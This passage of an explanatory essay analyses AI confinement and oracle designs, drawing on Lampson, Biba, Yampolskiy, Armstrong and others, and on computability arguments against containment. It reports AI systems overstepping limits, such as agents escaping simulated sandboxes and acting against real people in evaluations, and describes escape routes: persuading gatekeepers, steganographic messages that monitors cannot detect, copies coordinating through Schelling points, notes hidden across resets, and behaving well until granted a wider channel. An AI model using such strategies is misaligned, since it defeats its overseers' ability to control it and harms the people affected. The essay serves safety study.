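Invented figures can illustrate how these assumptions interact. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that somebody else's AI will cause a disaster, and that releasing a benign AI would halve that chance. If 10 percent of the AI systems that pass the operators' tests are dangerous and would cause a disaster if released, the total risk after a release is 23.5 percent, so releasing the AI is safer than keeping it confined. If 20 percent are dangerous, the total risk is 32 percent, and keeping the AI confined, as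 Yampolskiy proposes, is safer. The two policies are equally risky when about 18 percent of the systems that pass are dangerous. If the risk from somebody else's AI were only 5 percent, release would be safer only if less than 3 percent of the systems that pass were dangerous.

The disagreement is partly about how well people can test an AI and partly about what everyone else is doing. Chalmers's papers give Yampolskiy some support on the first point, because Chalmers thought an AI++ could behave in whatever way would get it released. His case for release is stronger for an AI+ only slightly more intelligent than its examiners.

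Chalmers's objection to the Nanny also weakens his argument here. He expected a safe system to take longer to build than an ordinary one of the same intelligence. An AI+ that has been confined, examined and found to be benign will be late for the same reason, unless its makers have a long lead. By the time they were ready to release it, a less careful developer might already have released a more capable one, and it would be too late to ensure that the first unconfined AI+ was benign.

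## Where a confined superintelligence differs from Lampson's confined program

Yampolskiy took the idea of confinement from Lampson, but a superintelligence differs from the service program Lampson described in 1973 in ways that affect which of his rules still help. Lampson was not writing about AI, and later writers have only partly compared the two cases, so most of the comparison here is interpretation.

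### Secrecy and integrity

Lampson's customer wants to keep a secret from the service's owner, while people who confine an AI mainly want to stop it from harmfully influencing them or anyone else. This goal is closer to integrity, which has different rules from secrecy.

Ken Biba set out the best-known rules for protecting integrity in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. In Biba's definition, a system has integrity if people can trust it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is a good one. An attacker can change that behaviour directly, by altering the system, or indirectly, by feeding it false data. Biba compares the direct attack to a stabbing and the indirect one to poisoning someone's food. A misleading answer from a confined AI would be more like the poison, because the operators would take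 it in willingly.

Under Biba's strict policy, every program and file has an integrity level, which reflects how far people can rely on it. Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, describes this policy as the dual of the Bell-LaPadula rules for secrecy, because it reverses the directions in which information may flow:

| | Secrecy (Bell-LaPadula) | Integrity (Biba's strict policy) |
|---|---|---|
| A program may read from | Its own level or lower | Its own level or higher |
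| A program may write to | Its own level or higher | Its own level or lower |
| Effect | Secrets cannot move down | Unreliable information cannot move up |

Biba's rules for programs also make sense for people. If an untested AI has a low integrity level and its operators have a high one, the operators may not read anything it writes. MITRE acknowledges that the strict policy has this kind of drawback, because it puts many files out of a program's reach. The leakproof singularity adds a secrecy rule in the other direction, which bars the AI from reading about humans. Ray (2018) points out in a lecture that if one label serves for both secrecy and integrity, no information can flow between the levels. Much the same is true of a leakproof world. Ray recommends separate labels, which would let operators decide what the AI may learn without also deciding what they will accept from it.

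Biba also described looser policies. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything but has to check what it reads before relying on it. A laboratory that reviews a confined AI's answers before using them is in effect following this policy. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may also read anything, but its level falls to that of the least reliable thing it has read. Applied to people, this would mean that an operator who had read the AI's messages could no longer approve its release, and neither could a colleague who relied on that operator's opinion. Test results would not help, because the AI's own behaviour produces them. Followed strictly, the policy would forbid people to base a decision to release an AI on anything it had said or done, which comes close to Yampolskiy's view that they should never release it.

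Shmatikov describes a milder rule for programs that disclose data on purpose. If a program gives out Alice's data once somebody has paid her, Alice must be able to trust the record of the payment. By the same reasoning, a decision to release an AI should rest on evidence the AI could not have forged, so good behaviour in front of observers is a poor basis for it.

Purdue's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's report, explains another basic difference between the two problems. A program can't leak a secret that it has never read, but it can introduce bad information without reading anything. A customer can therefore protect a secret by withholding it, whereas operators who tell an AI nothing about themselves may still get a false answer from it. Purdue concludes that secrecy does not require anyone to trust the programs, but integrity does. Lampson was concerned with secrecy, so he could hope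 to confine any program, honest or not, but the only equally general way to protect integrity is to ignore the program's output.

### The caller as the person at risk

Lampson defines a confined program as one that cannot transmit information to any other program "except its caller". The exemption makes sense for his program because the caller is a customer who supplied the data and is paying for the result. A confined AI's caller is the operator, who reads its answers and may have the power to release it. The AI could therefore satisfy Lampson's definition, with every covert channel closed, and still persuade the operator to let it out.

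Noninterference, which researchers at SRI developed and which is central to the seL4 proof, is stricter than Lampson's confinement because it doesn't exempt the caller. An AI whose actions could not influence what its operators saw would be no use to them. Ordinary programs sometimes have to break noninterference too. Shmatikov's example is a password check, which has to reveal whether a guess was right. The designer of a password check knows that a refusal reveals only that one possible password is wrong, but nobody could work out exactly what an AI's blueprint for an unfamiliar machine reveals.

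*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls a request for a new technology "an incredibly rich channel of influence". It also argues that people would have little hope of verifying that a superintelligence's invention did only what it was supposed to do. Testing involves a similar risk. A forum post, *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered*, credits Yampolskiy with observing that the channels researchers open to study a confined AI are dual-use, since the AI can use them too.

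Lampson's service also needs someone outside to receive what it leaks. In leak 5, the service signals by opening and closing files, but no information gets out unless the owner's program is watching those files and knows the code. An AI that relies on persuasion needs only a reader who understands its language, and the reader may not realise that anything unusual is happening.

An AI that sends a message through its computer's cooling fans gains nothing if nobody is listening. For a single AI with no allies, the covert channels that security researchers studied for decades may therefore matter less than they did for Lampson's service, while the screen matters much more.

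Other AI systems could act as the listeners, however. Schroeder de Witt imagines that the service and its owner are both learnt agents, systems that acquired their behaviour through training. They might communicate without an agreed code by relying on Schelling points, a game-theory term for choices that stand out to everyone involved. For example, two people who had to meet in an unfamiliar town might both go to the main railway station. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models settled on the same conventions in coordination games, and two copies of one model would presumably do so especially easily. Yampolskiy's 2012 paper concentrated on confining a single AI, but a laboratory that ran many copies would also have to treat each one as a possible accomplice of the others.

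### Masking an answer

Lampson's masking rule works for a bill because the customer can calculate the price in advance. It can't work the same way for an answer, because people who could easily calculate the answer themselves would have no reason to ask.

Masking can fail even for a bill. Schroeder de Witt considers a customer who can't run the billing routine, because it is part of a complicated proprietary program, and can judge only whether the total looks plausible. If the customer accepts any amount within a dollar of $42, the service could choose among 201 amounts and hide about 7.7 bits in each bill. An AI that gives superhuman answers has the same kind of freedom on a much larger scale, since it can choose any answer that its readers can't tell from a good one.

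In some cases, though, people can't produce an answer but can specify exactly what would count as one. Suppose the operators ask for the two prime factors of a large number, with the smaller factor first. Only one answer is correct, and a short program can check it. The AI can refuse to answer or delay its answer, but it can't choose what a correct answer contains. The operators have in effect masked the content of the answer without knowing it beforehand.

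A request for a mathematical proof gives the AI more choice in how to answer. A proof checker can reject invalid proofs, but if there are a million valid ones, the AI's choice among them can convey about 20 bits of information. Operators who only want to know whether the theorem is true can have the checker discard the proof and report that it was valid. A request for a new drug gives the AI far more choice, because nobody can write down everything a drug must not do. Masking therefore still has some use for answers, mainly where people can specify precisely what they want.

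Yampolskiy's safe questions, which people could in principle answer without the AI, are related to masking. The AI is useful because it saves them work, so they could check a random sample of its answers rather than all of them. This would soon expose an AI that cheated often, but if they checked one answer in ten, an AI that falsified a single answer would have a 90 percent chance of going undetected.

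A false answer counts as bad performance, the injury that Lampson set aside. He saw no general remedy for it except certifying the program. Certifying an AI looks harder. Schroeder de Witt argues that learnt agents generally have no complete specification of their behaviour, which makes exhaustive certification difficult in practice.

If Lampson's confined program performs badly, the customer has the bad results as evidence and can, for example, take an incorrect bill to court. But evidence helps only if somebody recognises it in time, and a superintelligence's bad performance may be as hard to notice as a leak. If an AI designed a drug whose worst effect appeared after ten years, millions of people might have taken it by then, and compensation would not undo the harm.

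### Memory, supervisors and unknown channels

Lampson's memoryless rule limits a learning agent more than an ordinary program, because a learning agent becomes more useful by remembering. Operators can still impose the rule by restoring a saved copy of the AI after each question, and *The AGI Containment Problem* favours containers that retain no data between tests. But the AI could then build on its earlier research results only if people gave those results back to it.

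If operators show a memoryless AI its earlier answers, those answers could serve as a storage channel. The AI might hide a note in software it wrote on Monday and read the note when the operators asked it to improve the software on Tuesday. Even without such notes, identical copies might reason in similar ways. Each could work out the same plan independently and contribute one harmless-looking piece of it, much as Schroeder de Witt's agents coordinate without an agreed code. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that a hundred runs of a memoryless AI are unrelated.

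The supervisor also differs. Lampson's is a program, and the seL4 proof shows how strong the grounds for trusting such a program can be. With a confined AI, a human gatekeeper does part of the supervisor's job. MITRE lists three requirements for a reference monitor, the part of a system that enforces access rules: it must check every access, be protected from tampering, and provably follow the policy. A human gatekeeper can't fully meet any of them, but tampering is the most serious problem. Ordinary messages don't alter a correct supervisor program, but people can change their minds because of what they read, as the persuasion experiments confirm.

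People do have one advantage over a supervisor program, because they may notice something suspicious that no rule anticipated. An attacker who knows about a flaw in the program can exploit it every time. This is a reason to keep people watching the AI, even if software takes over deciding what the AI may connect to.

Lampson doubted that designers could ever be sure they had listed every channel, but in 1973 their opponents were other programmers, who knew roughly as much as they did. A superintelligence may know of channels that no human has thought of. More capable AI could also help defenders interpret messages and reduce channel capacity, but Schroeder de Witt expects it to help attackers more, by making them better at hiding their messages and choosing more damaging things to send.

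Even a channel that has been listed may be impossible to police. Schroeder de Witt describes cryptographic schemes that hide a message in ordinary-looking output. Under certain assumptions, no monitor with realistic computing power can detect the message by reading the output. Some of these schemes work without a shared secret key. The receiver still has to know how to decode the message, so the schemes are more useful to an AI with an accomplice than to one trying to persuade its guard. None comes with a general guarantee against a monitor that alters the text, but rewording every answer makes the answers less useful, and a message hidden in the meaning of the text could survive.

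Greater intelligence helps an AI find channels, but it doesn't create a channel where nothing the AI does has any effect outside. Babcock's argument that engineers can anticipate whole types of vulnerability is still a reasonable answer for the computer, but it is less convincing for the human gatekeeper, because nobody has a comparable catalogue of the ways people can be wrong.

### What carries over

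Some of Lampson's approach applies to any kind of program. The most basic part is the assumption that the program may be hostile. *Guillotine* (2025), which proposes a hypervisor of the same name, argues that training an AI to behave well is not enough and that developers should also sandbox it while it runs. The hypervisor's design differs greatly from that of a traditional hypervisor because of the particular threats that rogue models pose.

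Lampson also wanted a method that would work without anyone understanding the program. This is even more valuable for AI, because people understand much less about how a trained model works than about a program that somebody wrote line by line. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a recent example. It deals with prompt injection, in which untrusted material, such as a web page, contains hidden instructions that an AI agent may obey when it reads them. The method classifies data by source and keeps the trusted data separate from the rest, without relying on anyone spotting the hidden instructions.

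Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for the agent's harness, the software that calls the model and runs the agent. They checked the proof with Lean. It covers agents that write their own code, and one version holds even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted input. The guarantee applies to every agent that runs in this harness, whatever model it uses. It does not cover what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes. It also covers only the flow of data through software, so it can't protect a person who believes a misleading answer.

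Lampson's cheaper alternative, limiting the capacity of covert channels, also carries over, since a channel too slow to carry the AI's code stays too slow however intelligent the AI is. But limiting the amount of information that leaks does not necessarily limit the harm. Schroeder de Witt argues that it does so only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender does not choose strategically what to leak.
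- The sender and receiver cannot settle on a damaging fact to communicate.
- The remaining capacity is too small to convey even the most damaging fact.

A megabyte of medical records contains eight million bits. Leaking ten of them at random would pose little risk to the patients, but an agent that could choose the ten bits might reveal whether each of ten particular people had a certain disease.

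Schroeder de Witt contrasts such an agent with an ordinary program, which has no reason to prefer the most damaging facts. The contrast seems too sharp, because the hostile owner in Lampson's story could have written the service to look for those facts. An AI could go further by reading the records and working out which facts would do the most damage, including some its makers never considered.

A tight enough limit on an AI's output can also help against persuasion. If the AI can send only one of four replies, its operators can decide beforehand how to respond to each, which they couldn't do for every possible page of text. However, they give up most of what the AI could tell them.

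### Which way the analogy points

The analogy with Lampson's confined program justifies some optimism about the technical side of confinement. Lampson thought that a trustworthy supervisor would be hard to write, but he argued that it was possible. His rules and the later proofs limit what programs can pass to one another, and those limits also apply to a superintelligence if the assumptions about the hardware are correct. An isolated computer with a verified supervisor and no accomplice nearby is a much better container than the shared machines Lampson had in mind.

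The analogy is of very little help in judging whether people can safely read a superintelligence's answers, because Lampson allowed the confined program to send information to its caller and set aside the possibility that it would do its job badly. Anyone who thinks an AI could mislead or persuade its readers despite their precautions therefore needs a separate argument. So does anyone who thinks the answers would be safe to read, since securing a computer doesn't make its users harder to fool.

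Turchin (2021) models confinement on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants, with several levels of defence, and concludes that many independent measures could probably contain a human-level AI but might not contain a superintelligence. A human supervisor can easily undermine the independence this approach requires. If five independent barriers each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. But if one operator can switch off all five, and the AI has a 1 percent chance of persuading that operator, the overall risk is about 1 percent, a thousand times higher. Strengthening the barriers would make almost no difference unless the laboratory also removed the operator's power to switch them all off.

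## The tradeoff between a useful answer and a safe output channel

The operators of a confined AI can make its output as narrow as they like, but an answer has practical value only if it can change what people do. Doctors gain nothing by asking the AI which of two drugs to prescribe if they would prescribe the same one whatever it told them. But if its answer decides which drug they prescribe, an AI that knows which is better can also steer them to the worse one. Chalmers makes the more general point that nobody can observe a virtual world without some effect on our own.

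The tradeoff can be stated exactly when operators list possible actions, ask the AI to pick one, and always follow its choice. An honest AI can improve the outcome by at most the difference in value between the best action on the list and the one the operators would have chosen unaided. If the AI is hostile, the outcome can be worse by as much as the difference between that unaided choice and the worst action. Adding actions to the list can raise either limit but never lower it, as long as the unaided choice stays the same. Removing bad actions limits the possible loss, but the operators have to recognise those actions without the AI's help.

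People may also value an answer for its own sake, such as a proof of a theorem that nobody will ever apply. If they can check an answer before acting on it, they can reject bad advice, so the possible gain no longer brings an equal risk.

### Why counting bits does not measure danger

Channel capacity, the usual measure for covert channels, depends on how many messages a receiver can tell apart, not on what the receiver does next. Twenty yes-or-no answers from a confined AI can select one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, courses of action. If the answers select a shade of paint for a bridge, the worst result is an ugly bridge, but the same number of bits could cause a mass poisoning if they select chemicals to add to a city's drinking water. A single bit can be more dangerous than either set of twenty if the question is whether to connect the AI to the internet.

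Each additional bit doubles the number of options people must vet. At one minute per option, a reviewer working around the clock would need 17 hours to inspect the 1,024 options that ten bits can select. Twenty bits would take two years, and thirty bits more than 2,000 years. A narrow channel is therefore safer mainly because people can examine every action the AI could recommend before they ask it to choose one.

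### Levels of communication and safe questions

Yampolskiy proposed a scale of security levels for talking to a confined AI, from unrestricted conversation to no communication at all. Between these extremes, an AI might choose from a fixed list of replies or send a short text that several people review. The 2024 survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* explains that the higher levels restrict both the AI's inputs and its outputs. Operators should start at a high level and relax the restrictions step by step until they can communicate as much as they need to.

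If operators relax the limits on an AI gradually, its good record under tight limits is poor evidence of how it would behave with more freedom. An AI that can only answer yes or no, for example, has had no chance to manipulate anyone in conversation. If the operators relax the limits whenever its answers prove useful, an AI that could better pursue its goals through a wider channel has a reason to be useful until it gets one. The operators could reduce this risk by deciding beforehand which level the work requires and stopping there.

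Yampolskiy thought an intermediate level was best, based on safe questions, which a human could answer without help from a superintelligence. He expected open-ended questions to give the AI opportunities for social engineering. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, and each would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. Yampolskiy considered this safe because the scientist could have found the answer alone and because a one-bit answer leaves little room for a hidden message. Experts could review each question before anyone asked it.

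The definition depends heavily on what a human "could" do. People could in principle find the prime factors of any number, but for a large enough number the known methods would take longer than the age of the universe. An AI that produced the factors today would be doing much more than saving time. Some questions are also easy for people but still harmful to answer, such as which of two safes is quicker to crack. Reviewers would therefore need to consider how long people would take to find the answer and what anyone could do with it.

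### Choosing between two treatments

Suppose doctors ask an AI which of two treatments works better, a safe question because they have already vetted both for dangerous side effects. One works for 60 percent of patients and the other for 40 percent, but the doctors do not know which is which. If they choose at random, the expected success rate is 50 percent. Honest advice raises it to 60 percent and hostile advice lowers it to 40 percent, so among 1,000 patients the AI can add or remove about 100 recoveries.

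A list with a wider range of success rates raises both figures:

| Success rates on the list | Random choice | Effect of honest advice | Effect of hostile advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.50 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.63 | +0.27 | −0.23 |

In the last row, the doctors vet the treatments and remove the worst one. This raises the lowest possible success rate from 0.1 to 0.4, and the AI can still direct them to the treatment with a success rate of 0.9.

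The doctors don't need to trust the AI very much to benefit from asking. With the original two treatments, if the AI is hostile with probability *p*, its advice changes the success rate by 0.1(1 − *p*) − 0.1*p* on average, which is positive whenever *p* is below one half. But if the wrong choice did a thousand times as much harm as the right one did good, asking would be worthwhile only if the chance of hostility was below about 1 in 1,000.

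The doctors can also test the advice afterwards. A clinical trial with about 100 patients in each group would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between these two treatments. But an AI that wanted to be released would have little reason to recommend the worse treatment, since good advice would earn it trust. A long record of good medical advice therefore would not rule out a plan to misuse that trust later.

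### Whether the advice only saves time

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Yampolskiy argues that an AI answering such a question does not really change the final outcome. It only speeds up the process, since the researcher could have found the better treatment anyway.

But time can matter a great deal. If exactly one of the two cancer cures works, a scientist who tries the right one first succeeds after three years, and one who tries the wrong one first succeeds after six. Choosing by coin toss takes four and a half years on average. Compared with that, honest advice saves 18 months, and hostile advice wastes 18 months, during which many patients would die.

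The argument also assumes that people will try the other option. A laboratory might run out of money after one failure. In the treatment example, doctors might adopt the treatment that works for 40 percent of patients and never test the other, because the one they have seems good enough. The AI's answer would then have determined the outcome.

Yampolskiy's argument is weakest when people ask many questions in a row. Someone tossing a coin has an even chance of matching the AI's answer to one question with two possible answers, but only a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of matching its answers to twenty. If a laboratory lets the AI choose between two harmless-looking experiments at each of twenty stages, the AI can lead the laboratory to a result it would almost certainly never have reached by chance. The AI may have made its choices to reach that result even if every question is safe by Yampolskiy's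 definition.

The laboratory could disrupt such a plan by ignoring some of the AI's answers at random. If it replaces one answer in five with a coin toss, the coin will contradict the AI about half the time, so each step matches the AI's answer with a probability of 0.9. A plan that depends on all twenty steps then has only a 12 percent chance of surviving, while the laboratory loses about a fifth of the benefit of honest advice. This works less well if the AI learns which answers people ignored and can revise its plan.

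Answers from different AI systems can combine in the same way. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes operators who are confident that no message of up to 5 bits is dangerous, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit reply. They ask one AI for half of the answer and another for the rest. Each half is safe alone, but together they could form a message that gets both systems released. The operators can prevent this if they can check the first half, reward that AI and shut it down before asking for the rest. The best questions for a narrow channel are therefore ones that people can divide into small parts and check one at a time.

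### Oracle AI

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined whether an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions, would be easier to control than AI in general. They saw no strong reason to think that AI would stop at the human level, and a superintelligence with flawed goals would have great power over the future. They considered this narrower design because controlling a superintelligence in general had proved considerably harder than people expected.

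They considered several precautions, which Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise:

- Operators mix questions whose answers they already know with questions whose answers they need.
- They leave out "honeypots", resources that would tempt the AI, in places it has orders not to touch.
- They give the same problem to several different kinds of AI and look for inconsistent answers.
- They reset the AI after each run, although it might find many ways around this, and it would help only with certain kinds of AI.
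- They nest one virtual world inside another, so that an AI that breaks out of one is still inside the next. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not find this very promising.

Test questions, honeypots and comparisons can catch a dishonest AI, but an AI that recognises them can avoid being caught. For example, it might notice that only the test questions have answers in published textbooks, and lie when answering the others. Even so, it would have to identify the tests correctly every time, which makes deception harder and riskier.

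Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not think confinement was enough by itself. An oracle that understood human psychology could still manipulate people through its answers. It might pretend to be benevolent or offer bribes. Its answers could also change the world in small ways that led to its release much later, so that nobody connected the release with the answers. They also warned that confinement is much less reliable when developers add it to an AI not designed for it.

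Even the rule that an oracle must do nothing except answer questions is hard to define. Any computer that answers a question uses electricity and gives off heat, and a forecast of heavy traffic can change the traffic if drivers hear it. The rule also doesn't specify what the AI should aim for when it answers. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's example, an oracle whose goal is to answer as many questions as possible, as fast as possible, might manipulate people into asking very easy ones. Another oracle might slant its answers to get more computing power from people, accepting some errors now to be more accurate later.

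Designers therefore have to consider the AI's goals as well as its surroundings, and goals are easy to get wrong. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom imagine an AI with a rule that it may painlessly kill someone who would die within a microsecond anyway, if this achieves some other good. An AI that could redefine its units of time might apply the rule to people with decades left to live. They conclude that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous.

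### Removing the reason to manipulate

Armstrong and O'Rourke took up the problem five years later with deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the confinement is perfect except for the answers, the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one possible answer would get it released. They tried to design an oracle with no reason to give that answer.

Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody reads what it has written. In a small, random share of cases, the system hides the answer from people, and an automatic scorer later compares it with what actually happened. In all other cases, the AI shuts down with no reward before anyone sees the answer. Its reward is

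*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value of the quantity in question, *o* is the AI's answer, and *S* is a score that rewards accuracy, such as −(*F* − *o*)². An answer that manipulated its readers would earn nothing, because the AI gets no reward when it has readers. Since the AI cannot know in advance which answers will count, it does best by making every answer accurate.

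This design gives people long, useful answers, and if the system hides 1 percent of them, people lose only 1 percent of the advice. But the scorer has to find out the truth in the hidden cases, so if the question is whether a treatment works, somebody must test the treatment. The AI also predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction, which may differ from what happens when people do.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference between hidden and public predictions with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company earned 70 percent of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60 percent of the predicted profit. For example, if a company would have earned 6 without a prediction and the network publicly predicted 6, the company earned 7.8. With training, the network's errors fell to zero for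 hidden predictions but not for public ones.

The counterfactual oracle requires an AI that cares only about its reward and a scorer it cannot manipulate. If training produced an AI that wanted to escape for some other reason, withholding the reward would not stop it. Lampson wanted confinement to work whatever the program was trying to do, and this design gives up that advantage in return for a much wider output channel.

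Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is a "low-bandwidth oracle", which can choose only from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. It can still help with subtle questions, such as which of several research projects is most promising. People could fund the project it names and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The comparison doesn't have to be objective, since people can judge which project they prefer.

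A low-bandwidth oracle is a poor choice where naming an outcome can make it happen. For example, if people ask which bank will fail next month and publish the answer, frightened customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The AI could then decide which bank fails while appearing only to predict it. Limiting the AI to a list of answers judged safe does not help if the harm comes from people believing one of them.

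### Answers that a machine can check

The case for a narrow or closely guarded channel is strongest for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Computer scientists call a large class of such problems NP. Aaronson's *The NP genie* uses the term non-technically in a thought experiment about a genie who answers "NP questions". The genie knows more than any being people have ever encountered, but it is not omniscient.

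Checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, can be valuable. Suppose a confined AI proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century, and wrote the proof in a formal language. A proof checker could verify each step, as Isabelle/HOL did for seL4, so mathematicians could accept the theorem without trusting the AI. Confining the AI would not make the proof less valid.

Even a formal proof millions of bits long can be a safer message than the single bit in the treatment example if the operators see only the checker's verdict. They then have to trust the checker, which is much simpler than the AI.

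People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it does. If they define "secure" badly, an AI can prove that an insecure program is secure, and the checker will accept the proof. A hostile AI might also send a malformed proof that exploits a fault in the checker. Operators could make this attack harder by running several independently written checkers on isolated machines.

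A correct answer can also be dangerous. Anyone can verify the prime factors of the number behind a bank's encryption key by multiplying them together, but a thief can use those factors to steal money. Checking answers protects people from an AI that lies, but not from a person who asks a harmful question, so someone has to control who may ask questions and what they may ask about.

Many useful problems have answers that are harder to check than a proof but easier to check than open-ended advice. An AI might plan delivery routes for a thousand vans, and a simple program could confirm that every parcel arrives and add up the distance. A manufacturer could check an AI-designed circuit against its specification, although the specification might not rule out every unwanted feature. Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute gives language translation as an example of a service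 that could be both safe and superintelligent. A translation system could still do harm by slightly slanting the wording of a treaty, but people could compare translations from several independent systems.

A new economic policy is harder to check this way, because its effects may take decades to appear and depend on everything else that happens in the meantime. The people who most want advice from a superintelligence will often want it on questions like this. They could still ask for the parts they can check, such as errors in their own calculations, and make the remaining judgements themselves. A confined AI used this way would be very useful, but much less useful than one whose advice they could simply follow.

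### What developers chose

Developers of leading models have mostly chosen wide channels. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026), AI systems can browse the internet, write and run code, and collaborate with other agents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier systems as increasingly working through long tasks with growing autonomy. By 2026, very many people were using such models. An AI that can run its own code does not have to persuade anyone to carry out each step.

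Vinge had argued that competition would lead to this kind of outcome, and in 2015 Sotala and Yampolskiy expected that oracles would not remain pure oracles for long. Trading programs already made decisions within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. Some missile defence systems gave their operators only a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Where speed brings an advantage, pausing for human approval loses some of it, and rivals may decide not to pause. Sotala and Yampolskiy also report James Miller's observation that someone close to death who cared mainly about staying alive might rationally free a dangerous AI for even a small chance of survival.

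An oracle can gain much of an agent's power without any change to its output channel. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss APACHE, a program that gives doctors medical advice. As doctors come to trust it, following its recommendations may become routine, and a doctor who disagrees may find them hard to challenge. Officials might also follow an AI's advice to the letter, because nobody could then blame them for a mistake. In such cases a person still approves every decision, but the approval is a formality. Human approval protects people only if the approvers have time to consider the advice and some reason to refuse it.

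The developers' choice shows that customers want work done, not just questions answered. It is much weaker evidence that wide channels are safe, particularly for a superintelligence like the one Yampolskiy imagined. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that recent models escape undetected from weak simulated sandboxes more often than earlier models.

Researchers who test AI face the same tradeoff, because a strictly confined test may not reveal what a system would do outside. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests of this kind, tightened its controls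 on internet access and began to monitor evaluations as they ran. By October it had resumed most of its evaluations, though the tighter controls presumably made them slightly less like a real attack.

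## Whether computability theory proves confinement impossible

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can calculate. A proof of this would be harder to answer than most objections to confinement, which concern particular designs or the people guarding the machine and might be met with better designs or guards. Versions of the paper had circulated since at least 2016, and the published one attracted a lot of press attention.

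### The halting problem

Some programs halt and others run forever, and it can be hard to tell which a program will do. The easy cases include a program that counts down from ten and stops at zero, which halts, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number, which does not. A harder case is a short program that tries all positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with every whole-number exponent *n* above 2, and stops if it finds that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. It never halts, because Fermat's last theorem is true, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem. Running the program would not have settled the question, since a program that has not stopped yet might still stop later.

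The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program would halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Suppose somebody had written one. A programmer could use it to build another program, here called Contrary, which works like this:

1. Contrary receives the text of a program.
2. It uses the procedure to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
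3. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, it stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if the procedure predicts that it will halt, and halts if the procedure predicts that it will run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so the procedure cannot exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare the procedure to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue must be wrong about any book whose author looks up the entry and does the opposite.

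Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no procedure gets every case right. Many individual cases may still be easy.

### A perfect test for harm

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that receives the state of the world as its input *D* and acts on the world through its output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a test, Harm(*R*, *D*), that decides whether running *R* on *D* would harm humans. Containment in this sense is closer to deciding whether to release an AI than to confinement in Lampson's sense.

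They prove that no such test exists by showing that it would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. *T* runs in isolation, so it cannot harm anyone by itself.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* finishes, carries out an instruction called HarmHumans.
3. If *T* halts, HaltHarm harms people. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful instruction.
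4. Apply the test for harm to HaltHarm. A correct answer about harm is also a correct answer about whether *T* halts.
5. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

For example, if *T* searched for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem, the test could be right about harm only if it was also right about the theorem.

The proof is sound. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could simulate any program on any input and that its programming language includes at least one instruction that harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

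### Recognising a superintelligence

Their other result uses a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to intelligence and conclude that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. The construction is much the same as before, except that a superintelligent program replaces HarmHumans, so the combination is superintelligent only if *T* halts.

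However, people usually judge a machine's intelligence by watching what it does, not by analyzing its code in advance. If a machine kept solving problems that had defeated the best experts, observers would recognize its intelligence. The result is more worrying for a machine that performs badly, because no general procedure could rule out abilities it has not used yet.

Rice's theorem also leaves some useful checks possible. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that the theorem does not apply to features of a program's description, such as whether the program has at most 100 internal states. A laboratory could therefore always enforce a limit on program size, though size is only a rough guide to intelligence.

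### From every program to a particular one

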